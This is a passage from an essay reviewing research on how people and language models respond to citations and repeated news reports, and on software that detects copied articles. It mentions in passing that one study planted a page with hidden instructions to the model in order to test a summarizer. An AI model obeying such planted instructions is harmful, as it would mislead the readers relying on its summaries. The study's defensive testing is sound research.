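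This result is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that long lists of links look like strong corroboration. Ding and colleagues suggest that one good citation may be enough to satisfy people. Readers may also see "[1,2,3,4,5]" after a short answer as decoration. Nothing on the page indicated that five sources had separately confirmed the answer, so the result doesn't show how people would react to the words "five independent sources".

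Participants seldom looked at the citations. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation number, which revealed the web address, as checking. Even by that generous standard, 83 of the 197 people who got citations checked at least one, and they did so for just under 10% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether they disliked what they found or checked because they were already suspicious.

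Some of the citations had nothing to do with the question, because the website had taken them at random from other participants' searches. In their abstract, the researchers write that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the results in the main text are narrower. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. When they had checked the random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73). The main text has no direct comparison between all the answers with random citations and those with none.

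The differences are also probably less certain than the statistics make them look. To test whether the number of citations mattered, Ding and colleagues treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person had supplied about ten of them. A generally trusting person was therefore counted about ten times, a version of the double counting that inflated the evidence on ondansetron.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment that provides better evidence about bad links. They showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, answers that Google's AI Overviews gave to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text for a given question, but the researchers varied what surrounded it. People rated how accurate, believable, complete, unbiased and trustworthy the answer was, and said whether they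 would share it with a friend.

Adding references and links raised both trust and willingness to share. Links that were broken, invented or otherwise wrong had the same effect as valid ones. The effect of links was largest among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. Participants who were shown links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this evidently didn't make the group as a whole warier of bad links.

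The effect of links on trust varied a good deal by topic. Links significantly raised trust for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs. For gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, the effect was too small or uncertain to detect. Perhaps people with firm opinions about gun control don't care much whether a paragraph has links. Splitting the sample by question also makes real effects harder to detect.

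If broken links can raise trust as much as good ones, three working links to reprints of the same story probably can too. The flaw in the reprint links is harder to notice, because a reader who clicks will find the summary's exact claim in a respectable newspaper.

### Confidence marks and percentages

An independent-source count partly indicates how confident readers should be, so it matters how people respond to such indicators. Li and Aral tested colour highlighting that showed how certain the AI was about parts of its answer. Some answers had only the uncertain passages highlighted, in orange, while others also had the confident passages highlighted in green. Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share, and orange alone lowered them more.

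Li and Aral conclude that such marks make people less trusting "whether that confidence is high or low". The experiment doesn't quite support that, because nobody saw an answer with only green marks. It does show that adding green marks did not fully offset the loss of trust caused by orange ones. Perhaps any colouring reminds people that the AI could be wrong.

Something similar could happen with the bridge. If a summary showed "one source" beside the claim about the cracks and "two sources" beside the claim about the closure, a reader might rightly become more doubtful about only the cracks. Or she might become more doubtful about both, although the closure deserves more confidence. Li and Aral measured how much people trusted the answers but not whether they trusted the accurate ones more, so we can't tell from their results which is more likely. A drop in trust isn't bad if trust was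 too high before.

Another part of their experiment tested something closer to a displayed source count. Some answers carried a line stating what percentage of users had found the answer helpful. The researchers picked these percentages at random, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others. On seven of the nine questions, people trusted answers with low percentages significantly less than those with high ones. So a number beside an AI answer can sway readers even when it is made up, and a wrong source count might be just as persuasive.

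People's reports of their own trust may understate how much an answer influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, participants mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they recognised. Most results on citations also rely on self-reported ratings. A source count could shift those ratings without changing what people believe, or it could influence their beliefs without their noticing.

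### When sources help people catch mistakes

Links can also help people judge an answer better. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

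When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. The links helped less when Theta also gave an explanation. Agreement with wrong answers then fell from 83% to 77%, and agreement with right ones rose from 78% to 80%. Explanations on their own made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

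Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. The others clicked often enough to make a difference, and 45 people wrote that they had overruled Theta when the linked pages contradicted it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suspect that the benefit came more from the linked sites' good reputation than from the pages' content, since people opened so few of them. But a good reputation alone would presumably have made the wrong answers more convincing too.

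Even with links, people accepted nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions. Their links were also all decent, but in Li and Aral's study, bad links raised trust as much as good ones, so adding sources to a summary doesn't necessarily improve it.

These links helped because the pages contradicted Theta. If Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a page with the population figures would show that it was wrong. Links to copies can't help when the original source is mistaken, because the copies agree with the summary. A reader who opens them may end up more confident than if she hadn't checked.

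Readers seem to want to know about the sources. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open two pieces of evidence without leaving the page, and they overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information they had. The researchers had deliberately left out who wrote it, but participants still tried to work out how reliable the unnamed sources were.

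The way a system presents evidence also affects whether readers catch errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking data that an AI has extracted from documents: the full text, selected passages, and an explanation by the AI. People could check quickly with the explanations but were less likely to catch errors. When a summary describes its sources, an AI has written that description too. If it wrongly presents two reprints as separate confirmations, readers may accept it because it sounds like an explanation.

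A brief notice might at least encourage readers to check sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Readers checked sources more with either notice, and most with the detailed one, but only the detailed notice lowered trust. The sample is small, and the notices described how journalists had used AI, not who stood behind a claim. Still, the study suggests that a short label can make readers more careful without lowering their trust in the article.

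### What happens when readers see the overlap in a picture

No published experiment appears to have tested how an independent-source count in an AI summary affects readers' beliefs. The closest may be an honours thesis, Le Leu's *Examining the Impact of a Reasoning Aid* (2021), which tested a diagram on a mock version of Twitter.

Le Leu had 605 people judge 24 claims, including the one about avocados. For each claim they saw six posts, which either all agreed, split five to one or split evenly. The posts on the main side came either from different people or all from one person, and they either made different arguments or repeated the same one. Some participants saw only the posts. Others also saw a diagram with an icon for each person on each side and a speech bubble for each post, with bubbles placed close together if their posts made the same point. A third group saw the diagram with the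 text of the posts blurred out.

Without the diagram, people relied mainly on the number of posts, but with it they paid more attention to how many people were posting and how varied their arguments were. Le Leu estimated from her statistical model that ten extra posts on one side would move a reader's rating by 13.5 points without the diagram and by 10.4 with it. Ten extra people and ten extra arguments would move it by 5.5 points without the diagram and by 15.2 with it. These figures are extrapolations, because nobody saw more than six posts at a time. The diagram also made little difference to how well the model predicted final ratings overall, since most people stayed close to their initial opinion.

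This is the best evidence that a display of sourcing can change how people weigh a claim. It suggests that many readers who are swayed by repetition don't want to be, and that they do better when they don't have to work out the overlap themselves. But Le Leu's participants read detailed instructions about the diagram and had to pass a short quiz on it before they could start, which people glancing at a search result won't do.

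The diagram also showed how many people had posted, not how many original sources they had drawn on. If six people had read the same article about avocados, it would have shown six icons. Their speech bubbles might have sat close together, but readers would have had to guess why.

Participants who couldn't read the posts responded to the number of people and arguments about as strongly as those who could. They trusted the diagram, which was fine in the experiment because the diagram was always right. In a real product, few readers would catch a wrong count, given this trust and the low rates of checking that Ding and Kim found.

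I expect that a correct count would help some readers, particularly if it came with a clear explanation that several outlets are repeating one person. A bare "1" would probably help fewer. Most people in the experiments didn't allow for shared sources even when they could see the names, and readers can't tell from a number alone why twelve newspapers should count as one source. Readers might also take a high count, such as "five independent sources", as a guarantee that the claim is true.

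A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give people a summary of the bridge story with links alone, with a count of independent sources for each claim, or with a sentence saying that all the reports of cracks come from one official. They would then ask how sure people are of the cracks and, separately, of the closure. A useful display would make people less sure of the cracks without making them doubt the closure. Some participants should also see a wrong count, such as six sources for the cracks, so researchers can measure how much harm it does.

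## Do language models count copies as confirmation?

A summary of the bridge story could begin "One ministry official says the bridge has cracks" or "The bridge has cracks". An AI summarizer chooses between such sentences before it displays any count of sources. If its language model treats twelve reprints as twelve confirmations, it will probably write the second, and a "one source" label below would then contradict that sentence.

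Researchers have tested how models respond to repeated claims, much as psychologists tested readers of the articles about Japan. The researchers mostly asked the models for a verdict or a probability instead of a summary, so the results show how much copies influence a model's judgment but not how it would word a summary.

### Eighty false claims about invented people

Metales and colleagues, who measured copying in the news, also ran one of the clearest of these tests. They made up 80 false claims about people who don't exist, so that the answers couldn't be in any model's training data. They gave four models each claim with one or more reports from invented outlets and required an answer of "True" or "False". Without any report, the models answered "True" for at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how often they answered "True" with reports.

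| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Accepting a claim after one report can be reasonable, since most reports are honest. But three copies of a report contain no more information than one, so they shouldn't make a model more likely to accept the claim. Llama 3.2 switched from "False" to "True" on 52 of the 80 claims when the copies appeared, and never switched the other way. phi4 behaved similarly. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so the copies could change few of its answers.

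Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the model accepted every claim after three differently worded reports. This suggests that it might also count rewrites like the broadcaster's as confirmation.

The forced choice doesn't explain these results. When "Unsure" was also an option, phi4 chose it for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 89% to 41%.

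The number of outlet names also affected how many claims the models accepted. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Copies from twelve newspapers could therefore mislead some models more than twelve copies from one site. But phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when the identical copies carried the famous names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, perhaps because word-for-word agreement between rivals looks suspicious.

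Adding copies didn't always make a model more likely to accept a claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and Metales and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. Some of phi4's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but its acceptance rate still dropped when the researchers excluded those answers.

Reports swayed models less when they contradicted well-known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of these false claims when given no report and 16% when given three copies of one. News is probably closer to the claims about invented people, because the events a model has to summarize often happen after its training ends.

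The percentages themselves are weak evidence of how current products behave. The test used small, compressed versions of Llama 3.2 and phi4, and Google has since released newer versions of both Gemini models.

### Telling the model about the copies

Adding a note that the reports are reprints (last column of the table) did not reliably fix the problem. The note had no effect on the two small models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a weak effect when there were three copies but a strong effect when there were ten, and the model then accepted only 20% of the claims.

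Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall to zero was an overcorrection, because a model that counted sources would have treated three reprints as one report and accepted about 64% of the claims. Gemini also rejected every true claim about invented people when the note was there. It evidently treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about the number of sources.

The model behaved more sensibly when it could answer "Unsure". It gave that answer for every claim that came with the note, close to its 89% for a single report. A summarizer doesn't have to choose between true and false either, since it can write that one official made the claim.

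A note that wrongly calls reports copies would still do damage. When Metales and colleagues described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance dropped from 100% to 36%. The model couldn't check the description, so a copy detector that mistook the official and the local reporter for one source could make it doubt a well-supported claim. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model.

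A plain table listing each report's outlet and original wire story worked better than the note for two models, even without an instruction. Acceptance fell to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, and was 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like the note, the table had no effect on phi4.

### When repetition beats a better source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what happens when sources disagree. They gave 13 publicly downloadable models two tables that contradicted each other about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They then added the names of fictional sources and measured how much the names changed the probability of each answer.

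Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Schuster and colleagues don't claim this order is right, and they note that an individual can sometimes be more credible than an institution.

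Repetition reversed the models' preference between sources. All 13 favoured a social media user over a government agency when the user's table appeared twice and the agency's appeared once. The repetition shifted their answers by an average of 30 percentage points, even though both copies carried the same user's name. When the two identical tables came from different users, the shift was only slightly larger, at 34 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was just 6 points.

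So these models gave a lot of weight to how often a text appeared and little to how many people vouched for it. This could be a problem even after a summarizer removes duplicates. If it merged the official's and the local reporter's accounts of the closure into one entry with both names, a model like these might treat the entry almost as if it had only one source.

In another experiment, *GroupQA*, paraphrased repetition changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of varied documents did, according to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents. This is consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to new wording.

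Schuster and colleagues first told the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. They then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, further to answer prompts with a repeated table as it answered the same prompts without the repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came in a comparison between a government agency and a claim with no source, where the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

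This result is encouraging for such a small model. The training taught it to ignore repetition but not to recognise a second independent source, and a summarizer has to do both.

### What newer models do when they know the sources

The best current models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly when told exactly how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues gave four of these models the cases they had used to compare counting rules, in which two sources issue three reports each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in all but two of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

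Two cheaper models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three perfect copies about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability in the prompt. Both ran with reasoning switched off, while the stronger models could reason a little before answering, so size alone may not explain the gap.

Weaker models cost much less, which gives companies a reason to use them, especially in search engines that answer huge numbers of queries. Shao and colleagues paid about $80 for 14,400 answers from Claude Opus 5.5, $1.26 for the same number from Claude Haiku 5.5, and 43 cents for the same number from GPT-6 Luna.

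Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 to count only the earliest report from each source cut its average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the other reports were pure copies. But when reports with the same source label were independent, the instruction raised its error from 0.014 to 0.043. It also raised the error of the two strongest models from almost zero to 0.044, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. A summarizer could make a similar mistake if it counted each newspaper once, even when two of the newspaper's reporters had separately interviewed different witnesses.

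Real reports don't come with a correlation coefficient. In a smaller follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Given the full figures, both had matched it in all 998. The models could not be expected to match it every time without the numbers, and at one level of dependence Claude Opus 5.5 still gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86, close to the correct 1.70.

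*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models with short stories instead of probability problems. In one comparison, two messengers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones. Replacing the shared observation with separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, also did well. Its choices shifted by only 2 points when one report appeared twice and by 6 when a second messenger repeated it, but by 59 when the second messenger had a separate observation.

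The models were less consistent when the stories also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. Independence then shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. In another test, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record. That policy can be reasonable, but it may lead a model to overlook a second witness.

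A model may also identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records changed none of its choices. Asking a summarizer whether two reports are independent is therefore a poor test of whether it uses that information.

Organising the evidence by source in a prompt can lead models to give separate observations more weight. Zhang and colleagues restated the facts for three Qwen models, either in prose or in a ledger arranged by source. Separate observations had 9 to 11 points more influence on the two larger models with the ledger than with the prose. Adding a rule for weighing evidence raised their influence on the smallest model from 36 to 58 points. Shao and colleagues found almost no average benefit from grouping reports by source, but their prompts already labelled every report's origin.

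Other evidence suggests that models make some allowance for dependence between sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in most models, repeated agreement added less than the effect of a single message would predict. But none of these experiments tested whether a current model, given twelve ordinary news pages, would discover that they all came from one official. The researchers supplied the origins or made them easy to find in the prompts.

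### A source that sounds rigorous

Even a model that counts sources correctly may misjudge how good they are. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of, for example, how many customers a company keeps. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which are recent but no longer the newest. In some versions, one source described a plausible method but reported an impossible result, such as a margin of error that would require millions of customers in a study of only 2,400.

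When the models reviewed that claim alone, they spotted the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, but in the chat they mostly did not challenge it. A bare claim had little influence when the other sources disagreed with it. A plausible method made a source more influential, and valid statistics increased its influence further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase.

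Noticing the flaw often didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that one margin seemed "unrealistically precise", then recommended giving the source "significant weight". Analysts made a similar mistake when they found Curveball more convincing because of his technical detail. In the bridge story, an anonymous post that invents crack widths to a tenth of a millimetre might sway a model more than an honest official who gives no measurements.

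Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check the statistics, and concluded that this produces general scepticism instead of better judgement. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. On their scale, 0 means the model's estimate follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the lone source. The instruction lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. That is a useful degree of selectivity, though other models showed less.

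### When several models agree

Some systems use more than one model to check a claim. Xie and Ni's, for example, uses two. Readers can do the same by asking several chatbots the same question. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often language models count copies as confirmation. They had models choose the better of two answers to a question and compared the choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges: five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. Under the formula for the effective number of sources, ten judges with that correlation are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones.

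Stronger models were right more often but shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91–93% of 400 pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. This estimate is rough because they made few errors, and the confidence interval for the correlation gives a range of about 1.3 to 1.6 independent judges.

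Using leading models from different companies didn't solve the problem, because their errors were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the errors of leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, so a panel of six leading models and five small ones was worth 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six leading models alone.

However, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best small panel, which consisted of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A few strong judges with similar weaknesses can be more accurate than a more varied group, just as one court filing can be better evidence than the accounts of several passers-by.

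Ignoring shared errors can also change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 questions and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. For one type of question, treating every vote as independent produced a significant result that disappeared under a sounder analysis in 28% of the samples. For mathematics, this happened in at most 2%.

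These figures come from judging the quality of answers, so they don't show how much weight to give three chatbots that agree about a news event. With news, the chatbots' answers may also all depend on the same page, as the shared errors in the Stanford audit suggest.

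## Can software tell a copy from an independent report?

The strongest models in these experiments weighed dependent reports well once researchers had told them which reports shared a source. A news app has to identify shared sources without that help. Software is good at recognising reprints, even lightly edited ones, but it misses most of the stories that journalists have rewritten in their own way.

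Those stories are common. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) searched by hand for the agency copy, press releases and earlier media reports behind 2,207 domestic news items that five British national newspapers published over two weeks in 2006. About 30% of the items repeated copy from agencies or other media almost word for word, and another 19% depended mainly on it. Readers would hardly have known, because the newspapers named a journalist as the author of 72% of the items and credited an agency for only 1%.

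For example, a front-page *Daily Telegraph* story about problems at Wembley Stadium carried a reporter's name. Most of its key facts and quotations had appeared the day before in copy from the Press Association (PA), the main agency for British domestic news, and the rest had appeared in the *Sun* and the *Evening Standard*.

When Lewis and colleagues also counted press releases and other publicity material, 60% of the items came wholly or mainly from ready-made text, and only 12% contained none that the researchers could find. Of 259 stories that seemed to rest entirely on publicity material, 47% closely matched agency copy, which suggests that the agency had reworked a press release and the newspaper had then reprinted the agency's version. A program that traced such a story only as far as PA would have missed the press release behind it.

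These figures are twenty years old and may overcount copying, because a reporter could have phoned the same people as the agency and got the same quotations. Lewis and colleagues think this unlikely, since most journalists read the agency's copy first. The figures may also miss some publicists' influence, because a publicist who arranges a few friendly interviews leaves no press release to find.

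The more recent figure of 18.9%, from Metales and colleagues, is lower mainly because it covers only near-identical text. They studied articles from 6,877 outlets, dated 2017 to 2019. About three-quarters of the genuine matches were agency copy or stories shared between outlets with the same owner.

The true share of near-copies must be higher than 18.9%, because the 200,000 articles were a random sample of about 28% of a larger collection. If a sampled article had only one copy in that collection, the copy had a 28% chance of being sampled too, whereas an article with twelve copies would almost certainly have kept at least one. Sampling therefore misses small-scale copying most, and it also makes large groups look smaller, so a story that thirteen outlets carried would typically show up with about four.

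### Matching strings of words

Most copy detectors look for strings of words that two articles share. For example, if a news agency writes, "The ministry closed the bridge on Tuesday because inspectors found cracks", and a newspaper prints, "The ministry closed the bridge on Tuesday because inspectors found damage", the two sentences share their first ten words.

The program first lists every run of five consecutive words in each sentence, such as "the ministry closed the bridge" and "ministry closed the bridge on". Each sentence has eleven words, so it has seven runs. The two sentences share six of them and differ only in the last. Together they contain eight different runs, so their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75.

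Checking every pair among 200,000 articles this way would take about 20 billion comparisons. To avoid that, the program gives each article a short fingerprint. It applies a hash function, a formula that turns each run of words into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number from each article. The probability that two articles have the same smallest number equals their overlap. Repeating this with 64 different hash functions gives each article a fingerprint of 64 numbers, and the two sentences about the bridge would match on about 48 of them. The program then sorts articles by parts of their fingerprints and compares only those that match on at least one part.

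Metales and colleagues treated two articles as near-copies if their estimated overlap was at least 0.6, a threshold the bridge sentences meet. Finally, the program joins matching pairs into groups. If the first article matches the second and the second matches the third, all three go into one group, even if the first and third don't match. This could group articles that have little in common, but it rarely did. In groups of three or more, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

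Changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in one of the sentences would break five of its seven runs. In a full article, the same change breaks five runs out of several hundred, so light editing makes little difference. Metales and colleagues trimmed 200 articles the way client newspapers do, and the program still linked 92% of them to the originals. Deleting boilerplate (every line that appeared in at least 20 articles) raised the share of matches that were correct from 82% to 97%, but the program then lost seven genuine matches.

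This method fails when a copy is reworded. "After inspectors found cracks, officials shut the bridge on Tuesday" gives the same information as the agency's sentence but shares no run of five words with it. Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite the same 200 articles, and the program didn't link any of the rewrites to its original.

One remedy is to compare meaning instead of wording, using neural networks that place similar texts close together. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) reports that such networks clearly outperformed hashing and word overlap on 27,210 historical newswire documents with 122,876 known duplicate pairs. But two reporters who separately cover the same bridge closure also produce texts with much the same meaning. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, rewrites typically scored between 0.89 and 0.98 for similarity to the original, depending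 on the network, and a small set of confirmed independent reports scored between 0.84 and 0.94.

### Counting new names and figures

Metales and colleagues therefore tried looking at what a later report adds. A reporter who has done her own work usually has new names, dates or numbers to include, which someone who only rewords a story does not.

Their program lists the people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and quotations in the later report, and works out what share of them is missing from the earlier one. If the share is below 40%, it treats the later report as a copy. Say the agency's story mentions the Transport Ministry, Mill Bridge, Tuesday and four cracks. If a machine rewrite repeats these four items and adds one more, its score is 1/5, or 20%, and it counts as a copy. If the local reporter's story contains eight items and only the bridge and the day are in the agency's story,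 its score is 6/8, or 75%, and it counts as separate.

If the broadcaster's rewrite repeats the agency's four items and adds the year the bridge opened, the number of cars that cross it each day, the name of the diversion and a comment from a driver, half of its items are new. The program would therefore count it as an independent report, even though everything it says about the cracks still comes from the official.

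To see how often this happens, two members of the team labelled 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event in different words. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent and that 63 came from the same source, such as one agency story or press release. The program wrongly merged one of the independent pairs, but it recognised only 11 of the 63 same-source pairs (17%).

| Type of report | Linked by matching words | Linked by the test for new items |
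|---|---|---|
| Edited reprints | 92% | not tested |
| Rewrites by the language model phi4 | 0% | 91% |
| phi4 rewrites with invented names and quotations | 0% | 74% |
| Journalists' own versions of shared material | 0% | 17% |
| Independent reports (linked by mistake) | 0% | 1% |

The last two rows show zeros for word matching because the team chose only pairs of articles with an overlap below 0.2.

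A stricter threshold would not help much. With a threshold of 50% instead of 40%, the test would catch 30% of the same-source pairs but would also merge 5% of the independent ones. Same-source articles added almost as much new material as independent ones, with a median of 57% new items against 68%. The test also can't distinguish agreement from contradiction, because "The minister confirmed the cracks" and "the minister denied the cracks" contain the same items.

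Simple word overlap did surprisingly well here. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, it would rank the same-source pair as more alike about 90% of the time, compared with little more than 60% for the test of names and figures. Some journalists evidently keep long passages of the original, though not enough to reach an overlap of 0.6. A much lower threshold for articles about the same event might therefore catch many of these rewrites, but Metales and colleagues didn't try one in their full system.

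### How the errors add up

A 17% detection rate would greatly inflate a displayed count of sources. Suppose nine newspapers each write their own version of one agency story, and a program compares each version with the original. It recognises 17% of them as copies and counts the rest as separate reports. On average it would show 1 + 9 × 0.83, or about 8.5, independent sources for a story that has one. The detection rate comes from only 63 pairs, but even at 29%, the top of its margin of error, the program would show more than seven. It might link a few more versions if it also compared the nine with one another.

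Reprints cause far less trouble. With nine edited reprints and a detection rate of 92%, the program would count about 1.7 sources on average. But if its misses were unrelated to each other, there would be a 53% chance that it missed at least one reprint and showed the reader "two sources" or more. That chance rises as more newspapers reprint the story.

The software's misses seem to cluster around certain articles. Metales and colleagues generated ten phi4 rewrites of each of 20 articles. If the misses were independent, the software would have missed at least one rewrite in 46% of these sets, but it did so in only 15%. A minority of articles apparently have copies that are all hard to recognise.

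Software often counts two dependent reports as separate sources but seldom counts two independent reports as one, so its count for a set of pages is closer to a maximum than to a best estimate.

### What shared mistakes reveal

Database researchers Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare detecting copied sources to how a teacher notices copying in a multiple-choice quiz. If two pupils give the same wrong answers, one probably copied from the other, whereas shared right answers may only mean that both studied.

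In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this idea into a formula. Suppose each website gets 20% of its own entries wrong, every question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other site. Two independent sites then give the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.004 (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 40 times as high. Copying makes a shared right answer only 1.2 times as likely (0.77 against 0.64).

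If the chance of copying starts at 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 91%, while five shared right answers would raise it only to 38%. An answer on which the sites differ divides the odds of copying by five.

The method can give each site a fraction of a vote, equal to the probability that the site found the answer for itself, rather than deciding outright whether it is a copier. If a site has a 91% chance of being a copier, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from elsewhere, the site gets 1 − 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.27 of a vote. Together with the site it may have copied, it counts as about 1.27 sources instead of two.

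The same three researchers tested this in *Data Fusion* on computer-science book listings from 877 online bookstores, which often gave the authors incorrectly. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Choosing the author list that most stores gave was right for 71% of the books, and allowing for copying raised this to 83%. Giving more weight to accurate stores and treating similar spellings as partial agreement brought it to 89%. Being copied was not a sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

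Shared mistakes can reveal a common source even when neither outlet has copied the other. If two officials give the same wrong width for a crack, they have probably read the same memo. Methods that compare wording would not detect this if two reporters wrote up the officials' statements differently.

News articles give the method much less evidence than bookstores do, though. Two stores may have hundreds of titles in common, while two articles about the bridge might share a dozen facts, most of them correct. If the agency's story has no mistakes, a rewrite can't repeat any. The program also needs some idea of which answers are wrong, and nobody may know that on the day a story breaks. Dong and colleagues handle this by alternating between estimating which answers are true and estimating which sources copy, using the latest estimate of one to update the other. *Data Fusion* warns that if the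 program ignores copying in the first round, it may accept a heavily copied error as true, and the copiers will then appear to share only correct answers.

An aggregator could compare outlets over months and learn which sites regularly repeat which others' errors. That would be useful background, but it wouldn't show whether a particular report is independent, because a broadcaster may rewrite a news agency's story in the morning and send its own reporter to the scene in the afternoon.

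### Rewarding sources that agree

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a newer method that is closer to what an AI summarizer does. The method scores each retrieved page by how well it agrees with the others, drops the low-scoring pages and writes the summary from the rest.

Their system randomly splits the pages into two groups, drafts a summary of each and breaks each summary into single claims. A language model then checks whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. This way, no page can influence the claims used to score it.

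A score based on agreement alone would be easy to exploit, because a page that contradicts everything agrees with every other page that does so. The score therefore takes how often two pages take the same side on the same claim and subtracts how often one page's side on one claim matches the other page's side on a different claim. If two careful pages agree on 80% of shared claims and match on 50% of pairs of different claims, their score is 0.3. Two pages that contradict everything match 100% of the time in both cases, so their score is zero. When Jiang and colleagues added four such pages, scoring by majority agreement rewarded them, while their score under the new method stayed near zero.

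On two sets of questions, ordinary summaries gave the right answer 25% and 16% of the time, because the researchers had included a false page and a page with hidden instructions to the model. Keeping only claims with majority support raised accuracy to 39% and 38%. The new method reached 72% and 77% and cost about seven cents a question.

But this doesn't count independent sources, because the method assumes that pages are independent, meaning that once the truth of a claim is fixed, one page's position gives no clue to another's. Jiang and colleagues explain that they need this assumption to separate informative agreement from copying, and they describe their assumptions as "an idealized lens" on the web. Reprints violate the independence assumption. The twelve newspapers would take the same side on every claim about the bridge, just as twelve careful reporters might, and would probably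 score very well.

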